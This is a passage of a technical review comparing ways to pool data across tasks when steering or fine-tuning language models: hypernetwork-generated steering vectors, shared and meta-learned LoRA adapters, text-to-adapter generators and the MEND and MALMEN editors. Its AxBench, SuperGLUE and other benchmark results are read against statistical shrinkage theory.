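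FLAS scored 1.015 on new concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 1.113 in the 9B model. With only one step, it scored 0.837 in the 2B model, compared with HyperSteer's 0.608, so taking several steps explains only part of FLAS's advantage. HyperSteer also has more than 26 times as many parameters as FLAS.

Jin and colleagues plotted the paths that activations take and found that every concept's path starts in the same direction, then bends toward its own region. This resembles a common mean plus a separate part for each task. To keep the separate parts from disappearing, they added a training penalty for producing similar directions for different concepts. Without the penalty, the network can converge early in training on a single direction for all concepts. Removing it lowered the final score from 1.015 to 0.932.

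*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) went further and shared the whole intervention, training one low-rank adapter on the attention weights and using it for every concept. The concept's description is part of the model's input, so the same adapter can have different effects for different concepts. A new task requires no further fitting. In effect, this is prompting a model that has been trained further to follow such prompts.

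Each training example for MetaSteer contains a question, a concept, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training uses direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the original model as the reference point. The next table compares MetaSteer with prompting on AxBench.

| Model | Prompting | MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1.62 |
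| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.53 | 1.59 |

These scores aren't comparable with HyperSteer's or FLAS's. Prompting gets 1.05 here for Gemma 2 2B, but about 0.76 in the other two papers. Part of the reason seems to be the order of averaging. The figures here match the harmonic mean of the three average scores, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three scores and then averages across answers. Suppose half the answers score 2, 2 and 2, and the other half leave out the concept and score 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives 1, but the harmonic mean of the averages (1, 2 and 2) is 1.5.

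MetaSteer also beat the best earlier method at making models answer in a particular language, which is some evidence that the adapter works on concepts unlike those in AxBench. On a test of personality traits, there was almost no difference between the methods. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, changed by less than 0.6 points in all six models. However, Jafari and colleagues found that the adapter can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

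Sharing can start as early as pretraining. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes MANCELLE-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained to respond to concept descriptions, so all concepts share all of its weights. The main test uses 100 AxBench concepts that were absent from all stages of training.

### How many tasks a generator needs

The company has 200 behaviors, while these methods learned from around 16,000 concepts. Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on between 10 and 16,000 steering prompts and found that each doubling raised its score on new prompts by about the same amount. Its best version outscored the separately trained vectors only when trained on the full set.

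FLAS also improved steadily as Jin and colleagues raised the number of training concepts from 9 to 16,000, with no sign of leveling off. It overtook prompting in Gemma 2 2B between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. With 500, it did worse than prompting, although increasing the steering strength partly made up for the small number of concepts.

Training a generator on only 200 tasks may not even save computation. Sun and colleagues measured how much computation HyperSteer needs per concept to match the loss of separately trained vectors, and fitted a curve to the results. For *c* concepts, in trillions of operations, it is

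cost per concept ≈ 88 + 1,521 · e^(−0.0034*c*)

A separately trained vector requires about 666. The curve gives about 860 for 200 concepts, drops below 666 at around 285 concepts, and approaches 88 as the number of concepts becomes very large.

However, the company doesn't have to supply all the tasks. A language model wrote AxBench's training answers, so the company could train a generator on those 16,000 concepts, or have a model write examples for thousands of concepts closer to its own. It can't easily produce a large collection of tasks like its unusual ones. In these experiments, the new concepts and the training concepts came from the same list of labels for features in Gemma 2, so the model probably already had a direction for most of them. A rule like "caution about dosage only when someone asks about medicine" is a different kind of task, and a generator that succeeds on AxBench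 might not be able to handle it.

HyperSteer does slightly better when it starts from a pretrained model. In a test on ten new concepts, it scored 0.623 when it started as a copy of Gemma and 0.582 from random weights. It also did better with more layers, scoring 0.623 with 20 and 0.549 with two.

### What a task's own examples could add

For a new concept, HyperSteer and FLAS produce purely synthetic estimates, because they use the concept's description and no examples. None of these experiments combines the prediction with a direct estimate, as the Fay–Herriot model would.

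The company could try this by predicting a vector from a behavior's description, computing another from its ten pairs, and taking a weighted average. To set the weight, it needs to know how large the prediction errors usually are. Sun and colleagues trained one description-only version of HyperSteer to copy the separately trained vectors directly, which is close to the regression in a Fay–Herriot model. A developer could measure how much such predictions differ from well-measured vectors for held-out concepts, subtract the part due to noise in those vectors, and use the remainder as the between-task variance *T*.

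In the company's hypothetical case, the vector from ten pairs has a squared error of 410. The next table shows what the error would be after averaging that vector with predictions of different quality, assuming the errors of the vector and the prediction are independent.

| Squared error of the prediction | Weight on the ten pairs | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.49 | 202 |
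| 200 | 0.33 | 134 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 36 |

The ten pairs are valuable only when the description predicts the vector poorly. The weighted average also requires the two vectors to have comparable lengths, so the company would first have to rescale them.

The AxBench scores show roughly how much these methods benefit from training on a concept's own examples. The description-only HyperSteer scored higher on concepts in its training set than on new ones, by 0.14 in the 2B model and 0.12 in the 9B model. For FLAS, the differences were only 0.01 and 0.07. Each training concept had 72 examples, and ten would presumably help less.

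AxBench probably understates the value of examples, though. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples to fit the descriptions, and the judge checks answers against the same descriptions, so the examples can add little information about the task. The same is true of some of the company's behaviors, such as "avoid slang". But ten samples of its house style may show habits that nobody has written down, like how long the sentences are or when writers use contractions. A vector predicted from the words "our house style" would miss these, so the ten pairs should get much more weight.

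### Comparison with prompting

Prompting also works from a description alone and needs neither a generator nor access to the model's activations. On AxBench's new concepts, it beat HyperSteer in both Gemma models. FLAS clearly beat prompting in the 2B model, by 1.015 to 0.762, but only by 1.113 to 1.091 in the 9B model. Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from earlier papers and tested FLAS on 100 new concepts of their own, so the 0.02 difference in the 9B model is weak evidence that FLAS is better.

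| Method | Shared across tasks | Used for a new task | Score on new concepts, Gemma 2 2B | Prompting, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | Hypernetwork | Description | 0.373 | 0.762 |
| HyperSteer, description and question | Hypernetwork | Description | 0.608 | 0.762 |
| FLAS | Network that moves activations | Description and one fixed strength | 1.015 | 0.762 |
| MetaSteer | Adapter | Description in the prompt | 1.51 | 1.05 |

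MetaSteer's advantage over prompting was smaller in the larger model of each of the three families. It fell from 0.65 to 0.23 for Llama, from 0.46 to 0.28 for Gemma and from 0.22 to 0.06 for Qwen. Larger models follow instructions better to begin with. None of these models has more than 9 billion parameters, so the advantage could well disappear in the much larger models that many companies use.

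The judge may also be biased toward the trained methods. *Steerable by Design* notes that, for AxBench's baselines, the same model wrote the training examples and scores the outputs. HyperSteer was trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's writing, while a prompted Gemma writes in its own style. Sun and colleagues got better scores by training on GPT-4o-mini's answers than on Gemma's, and suggest that one reason might be that the judge gives higher scores to its own writing.

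In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this overlap by having DeepSeek-V3.2 write the training examples and GPT-4o-mini judge the results. They compared 23 methods in the same two Gemma models. They trained HyperSteer and FLAS on only 500 concepts and tested them on concepts from that set, so every method had access to 144 examples of each concept. These are some of their results for the 2B model. The first three columns are changes on the judge's scale from 0 to 2. The last is the share of the overall improvement that remained when users wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

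| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in following instructions | Loss in fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA, one per concept | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Trained vector, one per concept | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |

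Here HyperSteer was worse than prompting on every measure. FLAS expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting but damaged the answers much more. Yang and colleagues also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics and safety. No activation steering method in either model expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

The LoRAs fitted to one concept at a time did better than HyperSteer and FLAS on every measure in the table. With 144 examples per concept, a separate adapter evidently has enough data that pooling over 500 concepts offers no advantage. This agrees with the shrinkage formulas, in which other tasks matter less as a task gains examples of its own.

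The ranking of the methods might change with ten examples per concept, which is what the company has. When Yang and colleagues reduced the number of examples for the 9B model, HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples of each concept, while LoRA and the separately trained vectors needed more data to approach theirs. Pooling should have this benefit but doesn't guarantee it, since FLAS also learns from all the concepts and still needed more data. Difference-of-means vectors, which use no data from other tasks, also kept a large share of their effect, although their full effect was much smaller.

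## Experiments on adapters: shared parts, learned priors and generated weights

LoRAs fitted to one concept at a time did well with 144 examples each, but with only ten they will probably need more help than vectors do. Researchers have tried to help by training part of the adapter on all the tasks, learning a good starting point for the adapter, or generating the whole adapter from text.

### One update for all tasks plus one for each

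The most direct way to pool adapters is to use two at once. Abdali and Cameron (2026), in *JIVEAdapter*, replace each weight matrix *W* for task *t* with

*W* + *J* + *Iₜ*

where *J* is the same for every task and *Iₜ* belongs to task *t* alone. Both are low-rank. During training, *J* receives gradients from every task and *Iₜ* only from its own, so *J* should pick up what the tasks have in common. The name comes from "joint and individual variation explained", a statistical method from 2013 that splits related datasets into shared and separate parts.

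Without a further rule the split would be arbitrary. Adding any matrix to *J* and subtracting it from every *Iₜ* leaves all the sums unchanged. Abdali and Cameron therefore require *Iₜ* to write its output in directions at right angles to those that *J* uses. If the columns of *U_J* are *J*'s output directions and the columns of *U* are those of *Iₜ*, the method replaces *U* with

*U* − *U_J U_J*ᵀ *U*

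which removes whatever part of *U* lies along *J*'s directions.

This rule could hurt an unusual task. Suppose most of the company's behaviors make the model more formal, so *J* pushes its output toward formality. A behavior that should make the model more casual needs the opposite push along the same directions, but its *Iₜ* can't write to those directions.

*J* and the individual parts also have separate rank budgets. One version of the method removes the directions that seem least important during training, and if all the parts shared a single budget, 200 individual parts could leave little rank for the one shared part. In the main experiments, each task had a total rank of about eight, half from *J* and half from *Iₜ*. This even split scored 82.26 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The score fell to 80.92 when *J* had only a quarter of the rank, but barely changed (82.14) when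 it had three quarters.

The next table shows average scores for DeBERTaV3-base, a small language model, on SuperGLUE and on GLUE, an older and easier set of eight tasks. HydraLoRA (2024) shares one *A* matrix across tasks and combines several *B* matrices. MTL-LoRA (2025) also shares *A* but puts a small task-specific matrix between *A* and *B*.

| Method | Shared across tasks | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
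|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Nothing | 87.90 | 78.41 |
| JIVEAdapter, one task at a time | Nothing | 89.44 | 78.65 |
| MTL-LoRA | *A* | 88.42 | 81.02 |
| HydraLoRA | *A* | 88.80 | 82.24 |
| JIVEAdapter, all tasks together | *J* | 89.07 | 82.06 |

Pooling raised JIVEAdapter's SuperGLUE score by 3.4 points and slightly lowered its GLUE score. The choice of what to share across tasks seems to matter less than whether to share at all, since the three pooled methods score within about 1.2 points of each other on both benchmarks. HydraLoRA's small lead on SuperGLUE comes mainly from a perfect score on the smallest task.

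All of these results come from a single random seed, and some of the gains may not be robust. The largest gain was on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, where pooling raised accuracy from 75.96 to 87.50. When Abdali and Cameron chose the ranks by their other method, WSC accuracy was only 78.85 and the SuperGLUE average was 81.21.

Extra rank didn't help either. On GLUE, raising the total rank from 4 to 16 lowered the average from 89.16 to 88.82. Large tasks gained a little, but the grammar task CoLA fell from 72.66 to 70.16, which Abdali and Cameron attribute to overfitting on small datasets.

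### Borrowing another task's part

For a new task, Abdali and Cameron freeze *J* and either train a new *Iₜ* or borrow one from the most similar earlier task. To find that task, they measure the overlap between the directions in which each task's gradients would push the weights. They keep the borrowed part's directions fixed and train only the strength of each, plus a new output layer for the new task's labels.

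They tested both options by holding out one task at a time. Seven of the tasks came from SuperGLUE. The other five were genres of text, such as fiction and phone calls, from MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

| Held-out tasks | Borrowed part | New part |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, mixed types | 70.62 | 81.82 |
| MNLI genres, one type | 89.33 | 89.36 |

Borrowing worked as well as training when the tasks were the same task in different settings, but it lost 11 points on the mixed tasks. A developer couldn't have predicted this from the overlap scores, which were around 0.2 in both groups. The scores also matched the two SuperGLUE tasks about whether one sentence follows from another with question-answering tasks instead of with each other.

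The comparison favors training a new part, because the held-out tasks had full training sets. A borrowed part has only a few hundred strengths to fit, whereas a new one has about 660,000 parameters. With ten examples, the new part could easily overfit, and the borrowed one might do better. The experiment also included no adapter trained from scratch on those tasks, so it's unclear how much the frozen *J* contributed to the 81.82.

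### Shared directions with separate coefficients

*J* is a common mean, so it is useful only if the tasks need roughly the same change. Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning*, share a subspace instead. Their method, CoLoRA, changes the weights for task *i* to

*W* + *B*Λ*ᵢA*

All tasks share *A* and *B*. Each task has its own small square matrix Λ*ᵢ*, which determines how the numbers that *A* computes from the activation combine before *B* maps them back. Two tasks can therefore use the same direction with opposite signs, as tasks for formal and casual writing would.

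At rank 8, Λ*ᵢ* has 64 entries. For one matrix of width 4,096, the company would fit 65,536 shared numbers and 12,800 task-specific ones across all 200 behaviors, compared with about 13 million for separate adapters. But CoLoRA has no extra term to capture what the shared directions miss. In a linear version of the problem, Magakyan and colleagues' error bound includes a term that remains however much data there is, unless all tasks have exactly the same subspace.

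The CoLoRA experiments used Qwen 2.5 1.5B and simple text-processing tasks, such as removing the even numbers from a list. Each task had 50 examples, and training used groups of four tasks. To show what plentiful data could achieve, a separate LoRA was trained for each task on 600 examples. The scores are averages over the 18 groups, and a score of 1 means that the output matches the correct answer.

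| Groups | Alone, 50 examples | CoLoRA, 50 examples | Alone, 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine least similar | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.766 |
| Nine most similar | 0.783 | 0.829 | 0.950 |
| All 18 | 0.714 | 0.743 | 0.858 |

Overall, pooling closed a fifth of the performance gap between training on 50 examples and training on 600. It closed 28% in the more similar groups and 9% in the others. In the three least similar groups, training each task alone worked better. ALoRA, which shares only *B*, averaged 0.710, so sharing less of the adapter gave no benefit over training alone.

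Pooling 20 related tasks helped more. The average score rose from 0.807 to 0.871, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 53% to 70%. Three tasks got worse, and the score on one of them fell from 0.253 to 0.175.

The choice of partners matters a great deal. When the task was removing even numbers, the score was 0.77 with the least similar partners and 0.92 with the most similar. But Magakyan and colleagues measured similarity by training a LoRA on 600 examples of each task and comparing the results. The company couldn't do that with ten examples, so it would have to choose partners from the behaviors' descriptions or by a noisier measurement.

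### Fifteen tasks and more

Tasks are more likely to conflict as their number grows. Tian, Ledent and Sun (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, report that when they simply averaged the outputs of the tasks' adapters, accuracy on DOTA, a set of aerial images, fell from 88.2% with five tasks to 2.0% with fifteen. This averaging is close to complete pooling.

The fall mostly disappears when a small network, called a router, sets each adapter's weight based on the input. HydraLoRA scored about 89% on the fifteen DOTA tasks with a router and 18% with equal weights. Tian and colleagues' own method, mtLoRA, did best of the pooled methods at 91.7%, but a single-task LoRA reached 94.5%, so pooling gave no benefit on DOTA. If the company knows which behavior it wants for a given request, it can select that behavior's adapter itself and doesn't need a router.

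Tian and colleagues also split each *B* matrix into directions, ordered by strength, to see which parts of the adapters the tasks share. Alignment between tasks was 89% for the strongest fifth of the directions and 3% for the weakest half. This suggests a problem with penalizing all overlap between adapters, a common remedy for conflict. On a set of reasoning tasks, a mild penalty raised accuracy by 1.7 points, but a penalty four times as strong removed the gain.

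mtLoRA applies the penalty mainly to weak directions, with a weight of

exp(−*σ* / average *σ*)

where *σ* is a direction's strength. This leaves the strong, shared directions almost free to overlap. The effect was modest. Across four benchmarks, the selective penalty raised average accuracy from 63.2% to 63.8%. Most of mtLoRA's advantage over HydraLoRA came from attaching adapters to whole blocks of the network instead of individual matrices, which raised the average from 61.1% to 63.2%.

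### A starting point learned from many tasks

A developer can also pool tasks without keeping any shared part in the finished adapter. *MAML*, a method from 2017, looks for starting weights θ from which a few training steps work well on any task. It first takes a step on task *i*,

θ*ᵢ* = θ − α · (gradient of task *i*'s loss at θ)

and then adjusts θ to reduce the losses at the new points θ*ᵢ*. The second step requires the gradient of a gradient, and the method keeps a copy of the weights for every task, so it is expensive for large models.

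*Reptile*, from 2018, is a cheaper approximation. It trains on one task for a few ordinary steps, reaches θ*ᵢ*, and moves the starting point part of the way there:

θ ← θ + ε(θ*ᵢ* − θ)

It then repeats this with another task. Over time, θ settles somewhere close to good solutions for many tasks.

Starting near the other tasks' solutions and stopping early is a form of shrinkage. Suppose that the loss for one weight is a parabola with curvature *h* and its lowest point at *x*, the value that best fits the new task's examples. Each gradient step with learning rate α multiplies the distance to *x* by (1 − α*h*). After *k* steps, the weight is

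*w·x* + (1 − *w*)·θ, with *w* = 1 − (1 − α*h*)*ᵏ*

This is the same weighted average as in partial pooling, except that the number of steps sets *w*. If α*h* is 0.1, five steps give the task's own examples a weight of 0.41 and fifty give them 0.99. A developer who always takes five steps uses the same *w* for a task with five examples as for one with 500, unless they also change the learning rate.

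### ABMLL and its prior over weights

*Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Snell and Griffiths, 2025) makes the prior explicit. In its method, ABMLL, global weights θ define a normal distribution from which each task's weights φ*ᵢ* are drawn, with a mean and a variance for every entry of the adapted matrices. The task weights also have their own mean and variance, which represent uncertainty about them. Storing these means and variances in full would take too much memory, so ABMLL computes them from four pairs of LoRA matrices. Its peak memory was only 7.6% higher than that of ordinary LoRA.

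For each task, training minimizes

(error on the task's examples) + β · KL(task weights, prior from θ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. (A further term keeps θ close to a fixed prior of its own.) For two normal distributions, the KL term contains

(task mean − global mean)² / (2*T*)

where *T* is the variance of the prior, so it penalizes a task for moving away from the others. In the simple case of one weight, with *n* examples that have noise variance *S* and average *x*, the best task mean is

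*w·x* + (1 − *w*)·(global mean), with *w* = *T* / (*T* + β·*S/n*)

With β = 1, this is the shrinkage weight from the statistical theory. A larger β pulls the tasks closer together.

In practice β = 1 worked badly. The table shows accuracy on new classification tasks at four settings.

| β | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 70.4% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 75.2% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 60.6% |

ABMLL may still pool substantially with a best value of 10⁻⁸. The KL term is summed over a huge number of weights and can overwhelm the error on a few examples, so it needs a small multiplier. The weight *w* also depends on β relative to the prior variance *T*, which may itself be tiny.

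The poor result at β = 10⁻¹⁶ probably differs from what fitting each task alone would give. ABMLL updates the global weights from the tasks only through the KL term, and it resets the task weights to the global values after each task. With β near zero, little of what the method learns on one task would carry over to the next.

When adapting to a new task, ABMLL leaves out the KL term. It starts from the global weights and takes five gradient steps on the new task's examples. At this stage it therefore pools information as Reptile does, by starting from a good point and stopping early.

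### How much the learned prior helped

Zhang and colleagues tested ABMLL on multiple-choice tasks from two collections, CrossFit and UnifiedQA. They call the adaptation to new tasks "5-shot", but it uses five batches of two examples, or ten in total, the same number as the company's pairs.

Zhang and colleagues compared ABMLL with three other ways of using the source tasks. The first was complete pooling, with ordinary LoRA trained on all the source data in random order. The second was a control trained on one task at a time, in the same order as ABMLL but without global weights. The third was Reptile. They write that all models were then adapted on the new task's examples. If that includes the off-the-shelf model, its column shows what ten examples achieve without pooling. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

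| Test tasks | Off the shelf | Ordinary LoRA | One task at a time | Reptile | ABMLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3 8B* | | | | | |
| Classification, similar training tasks | 26.1 | 71.6 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 75.2 |
| Classification, mixed training tasks | 26.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Inference between sentences | 57.6 | 78.5 | 75.5 | 83.3 | 82.2 |
| Paraphrase | 57.0 | 59.9 | 55.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
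| Knowledge questions | 71.8 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 77.4 |
| *Qwen2 7B* | | | | | |
| Classification, similar training tasks | 60.5 | 66.3 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| Classification, mixed training tasks | 60.5 | 66.0 | 67.4 | 70.0 | 72.4 |
| Inference between sentences | 69.3 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 82.6 | 83.6 |
| Paraphrase | 57.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 66.1 |
| Knowledge questions | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 77.2 |

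Averaged over the ten rows, ABMLL scored 74.3, Reptile 73.6, ordinary LoRA 71.0 and the control 70.9. Learning a starting point gave about three points more than complete pooling, and ABMLL's explicit prior added less than one more point. Reptile scored higher than ABMLL in four rows, though some of those differences are within the error margins. On knowledge questions in Qwen2, ABMLL did no better than the off-the-shelf model.

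The control shows that the order of training can matter as much as the prior. With Llama 3, on classification with similar training tasks, ABMLL beat ordinary LoRA by 3.6 points, and the control achieved 2.9 points of that gain just by training on one task at a time. On paraphrase, the control scored below the off-the-shelf model, so it isn't a dependable substitute for ABMLL.

A Bayesian method should also give a better idea of when the model is likely to be wrong. On that test, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.26 for ABMLL, 0.28 for Reptile and 0.32 for ordinary LoRA. ABMLL is an improvement, but a model with an average gap of 26 percentage points is still badly calibrated.

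The simplest way to use a new task's examples is to put them in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues combined this with each training method, and the benefits partly added up. On the same classification test, with examples in the prompts, Llama 3's accuracy was 71.0% after ordinary training and 77.4% after ABMLL. But for Qwen2 on inference between sentences, ordinary training was more accurate than ABMLL, at 83.8% compared with 82.6%.

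The first classification test had 34 source tasks with about 2,000 examples each, so only the new tasks were short of data. The company, however, has ten pairs for each behavior, including those from which it would have to learn the prior. It could first train on large public datasets, but those may have little in common with house style or cautions about dosage.

Kim and Hospedales had also proposed a hierarchical Bayesian method for LoRA in *LiFT* (2025). According to Zhang and colleagues, its number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of tasks, which limited it to smaller models. This may not be a serious drawback for the company, which has to store an adapter for each of its 200 behaviors anyway.

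### Generating an adapter from text

A hypernetwork can produce an adapter for a new task without training on that task. Text-to-LoRA (2025) converts a description of the task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. A small hypernetwork then takes the embedding and outputs the adapter.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, argue that designs like this one produce each piece of the adapter separately and so can't coordinate the pieces. SHINE is one of the two generators whose adapters were so similar in Yang and colleagues' measurements. It uses the language model itself to read the text, followed by 148 placeholder tokens, and collects the activations for these tokens at every layer. In Qwen3 8B, that is about 600,000 numbers per layer, enough to fill a rank-8 adapter for all of the layer's matrices. A small transformer passes information across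 the layers and placeholder tokens, and SHINE then cuts the result into *A* and *B* matrices.

SHINE first learned, from 6 billion tokens, to generate adapters that let the model repeat or complete a text. It then learned to generate adapters that let the model answer questions about a passage without the passage in its context. Liu and colleagues tested this on new passages from the MS MARCO dataset, scoring each answer by its word overlap with the correct one.

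| Method | Score | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 23.2 | None |
| LoRA trained on five conversations about the passage | 33.0 | 29.3 seconds |
| SHINE | 55.6 | 0.3 seconds |
| Passage in the prompt | 69.4 | None |

SHINE achieved 70% of the improvement that came from putting the passage in the prompt, while the separately trained LoRA achieved 21%. This is one of the larger advantages for pooling in these experiments. The advantage holds for passages like those SHINE had seen in training, since three quarters of its question-answering data at that stage came from the same dataset. On SQuAD, another question-answering test, SHINE's score fell from 63.6 to 37.5 when Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to lengthen the passages to about 2,000 tokens.

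*Parametric Skills* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SHINE can change a model's behavior, which is different from storing a passage. Zhao and colleagues gave SHINE written instructions for a kind of task and tested the resulting adapters on two benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based world, such as heating something and putting it away. SkillEval tests the use of instructions in longer computer tasks. Zhao and colleagues also trained SHINE further, first to reproduce about 101,000 written task instructions and then on worked examples of following them, and called this version ParametricSkills.

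| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen3 8B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | SkillEval, Qwen3 8B | SkillEval, Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 56.6 | 57.3 | 43.6 | 60.2 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 75.9 | 63.5 | 42.5 | 61.0 |
| SHINE | 18.6 | 42.3 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.2 | 94.5 | 53.0 | 62.0 |
| ParametricSkills | 93.4 | 95.3 | 48.9 | 63.1 |

SHINE's adapters made both models perform much worse than they did with no instructions. Its generator had learned to store facts but evidently not to turn instructions into behavior. ParametricSkills fixed this, and relied heavily on worked examples to do so. Removing the first set of them lowered Qwen3.5 9B's SkillEval score from 63.1 to 50.1, whereas removing the practice in reproducing instructions lowered it only to 59.9.

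The most informative comparison is with the ordinary LoRA, which came within about two points of ParametricSkills on ALFWorld and beat it on SkillEval in Qwen3 8B. In a third model, Qwen3.5 4B, ParametricSkills scored clearly higher on ALFWorld (90.2 against 82.1) but lower on SkillEval (57.8 against 61.4). Generating a separate adapter from each set of instructions therefore has no consistent advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on these benchmarks.

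Generation may be more useful when a user wants several changes at once. On tasks that need two or three sets of instructions, Zhao and colleagues found that generating one adapter from the combined instructions scored 50.9, compared with 44.3 for averaging separately generated adapters. A company with 200 behaviors could generate one adapter for each combination users request, as long as the behaviors are easy to describe.

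Like HyperSteer's vectors, these adapters are purely synthetic estimates. The company could start from a generated adapter and take a few gradient steps on its ten pairs. The earlier formula for *w* would then apply, with the prediction from the text replacing the other tasks' average.

### What pooling is worth in examples

An experiment must vary the number of examples per task to measure data efficiency. Only Magakyan and colleagues did so in these comparisons, and they tested just two sizes, 50 and 600 examples, using 600 only for tasks trained alone. Abdali and Cameron used full training sets, and Zhang and colleagues always adapted to new tasks with ten examples. Tian and colleagues varied the number of tasks. SHINE and ParametricSkills take a text as input and use no examples of the new task.

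The two points allow a rough estimate of how many examples pooling replaced, if we assume that a separately trained LoRA gains the same amount each time its examples double. Its score rises from 0.714 with 50 examples to 0.858 with 600, or about 0.040 per doubling. At that rate, a LoRA trained alone would need about 82 examples to reach CoLoRA's 0.743. The 150 examples from the other three tasks in the group therefore helped about as much as 32 more examples from the task itself would have. The equivalent number was about 50 in the nine most similar groups and about 13 in the nine least similar.

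In the shrinkage theory, which assumes that the shared part is already known, pooling is worth a fixed number of extra examples, however many the task already has. If that were true here, 32 extra examples would help a task with 600 only slightly but would roughly quadruple the effective sample of a task with ten. But three partner tasks with ten examples each would provide only 30 examples for learning the shared part, so a task with ten examples would need many more partners to get the same benefit.

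## Experiments on edits: editors trained across many corrections

Correcting a fact is an extreme case of a task with few examples, because there is usually only one. Suppose a model from 2019 still names Theresa May as the British prime minister, and the developer wants it to name Boris Johnson. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues note in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) that fine-tuning on a single correction tends to overfit. The model may give the new answer to the original question but not to "Who is the UK PM?", or its answers to unrelated questions may change.

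One example isn't enough to determine which weight changes would generalize, but past corrections might be. Mitchell and colleagues' method, MEND, trains a small editor network on many corrections so that it can turn a new one into a better weight update than fine-tuning would.

### How MEND edits a fact

MEND starts from the fine-tuning gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to make the new answer more probable. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, this gradient has almost 17 million entries, so even a linear map from it to a rank-one update would need about 137 billion parameters.

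Fortunately, the gradient has a simple structure. If a layer receives the input *u* for some token and multiplies it by *W*, that token's gradient is

*δu*ᵀ

where *δ* describes how the loss changes with each entry of the layer's output. This is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and the 8,192 numbers in *u* and *δ* determine it completely. The gradient for the whole correction is the sum of these matrices over its tokens.

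For each token, the editor takes *u* and *δ* and outputs two new vectors of the same lengths, *ũ* and *δ̃*. The edited weights are

*W* − α · (sum of *δ̃ũ*ᵀ over the tokens)

where α is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. Before training, the editor returns *u* and *δ* unchanged, so MEND begins as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Each training example for the editor consists of a correction, a rephrased version of its question and an unrelated question. MEND makes the edit and then computes

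loss = *c* · (−log probability of the new answer to the rephrased question) + KL(original model, edited model)

The second term measures how much the edit changed the model's answer to the unrelated question, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. Training adjusts only the editor. Mitchell and colleagues report that training the editor takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with over 10 billion parameters.

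MEND pools a rule for turning gradients into updates. It doesn't pool the facts themselves, since knowing the name of the prime minister doesn't help work out which team Messi plays for. For example, part of the gradient for one correction might make "Boris Johnson" a more likely answer to every question. If the gradients of other corrections contain similar parts, the editor can learn to remove them. MEND differs in this from meta-learned adapters, which pool a good starting point rather than the way to update from it.

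The raw gradient is like a direct estimate in statistics, and the editor is like the formula that adjusts it. James–Stein estimates only a mean and a weight from the other tasks, while MEND trains a whole network on them. The network can make more complicated adjustments but probably needs many more tasks to learn them.

### Making many edits at once

MEND makes several edits together by adding up their updates. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023) point out that these updates can cancel each other out.

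Suppose two edits have unit-length layer inputs *u*₁ and *u*₂ with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The first edit should change the layer's output by *d* and the second by −*d*. If each update responds only to the direction of its own input, their sum changes the output for *u*₁ by *d* − 0.9*d*, or 0.1*d*.

Tan and colleagues' method, MALMEN, looks for a single update *S* that comes as close as possible to the intended change *dⱼ* for every input *uⱼ*. It minimizes

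(sum of |*Suⱼ* − *dⱼ*|² over all inputs) + λ|*S*|²

This is a least-squares problem with the solution

*S* = *DU*ᵀ(*UU*ᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹

where the columns of *U* are the inputs and the columns of *D* are the intended changes. In the example, with λ close to zero, both inputs get almost exactly the changes intended for them. However, the update is ten times as large as the simple sum, so it could disturb other inputs. With λ = 0.1, it is half that size and makes half of each intended change. MALMEN learns λ from the training edits.

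MALMEN could edit hundreds of times as many facts as MEND with the same editor architecture, and it did better than MEMIT. If the company's users wanted all 200 of its changes at once, it could combine them as MALMEN does.

### Training the editor on what follows from a fact

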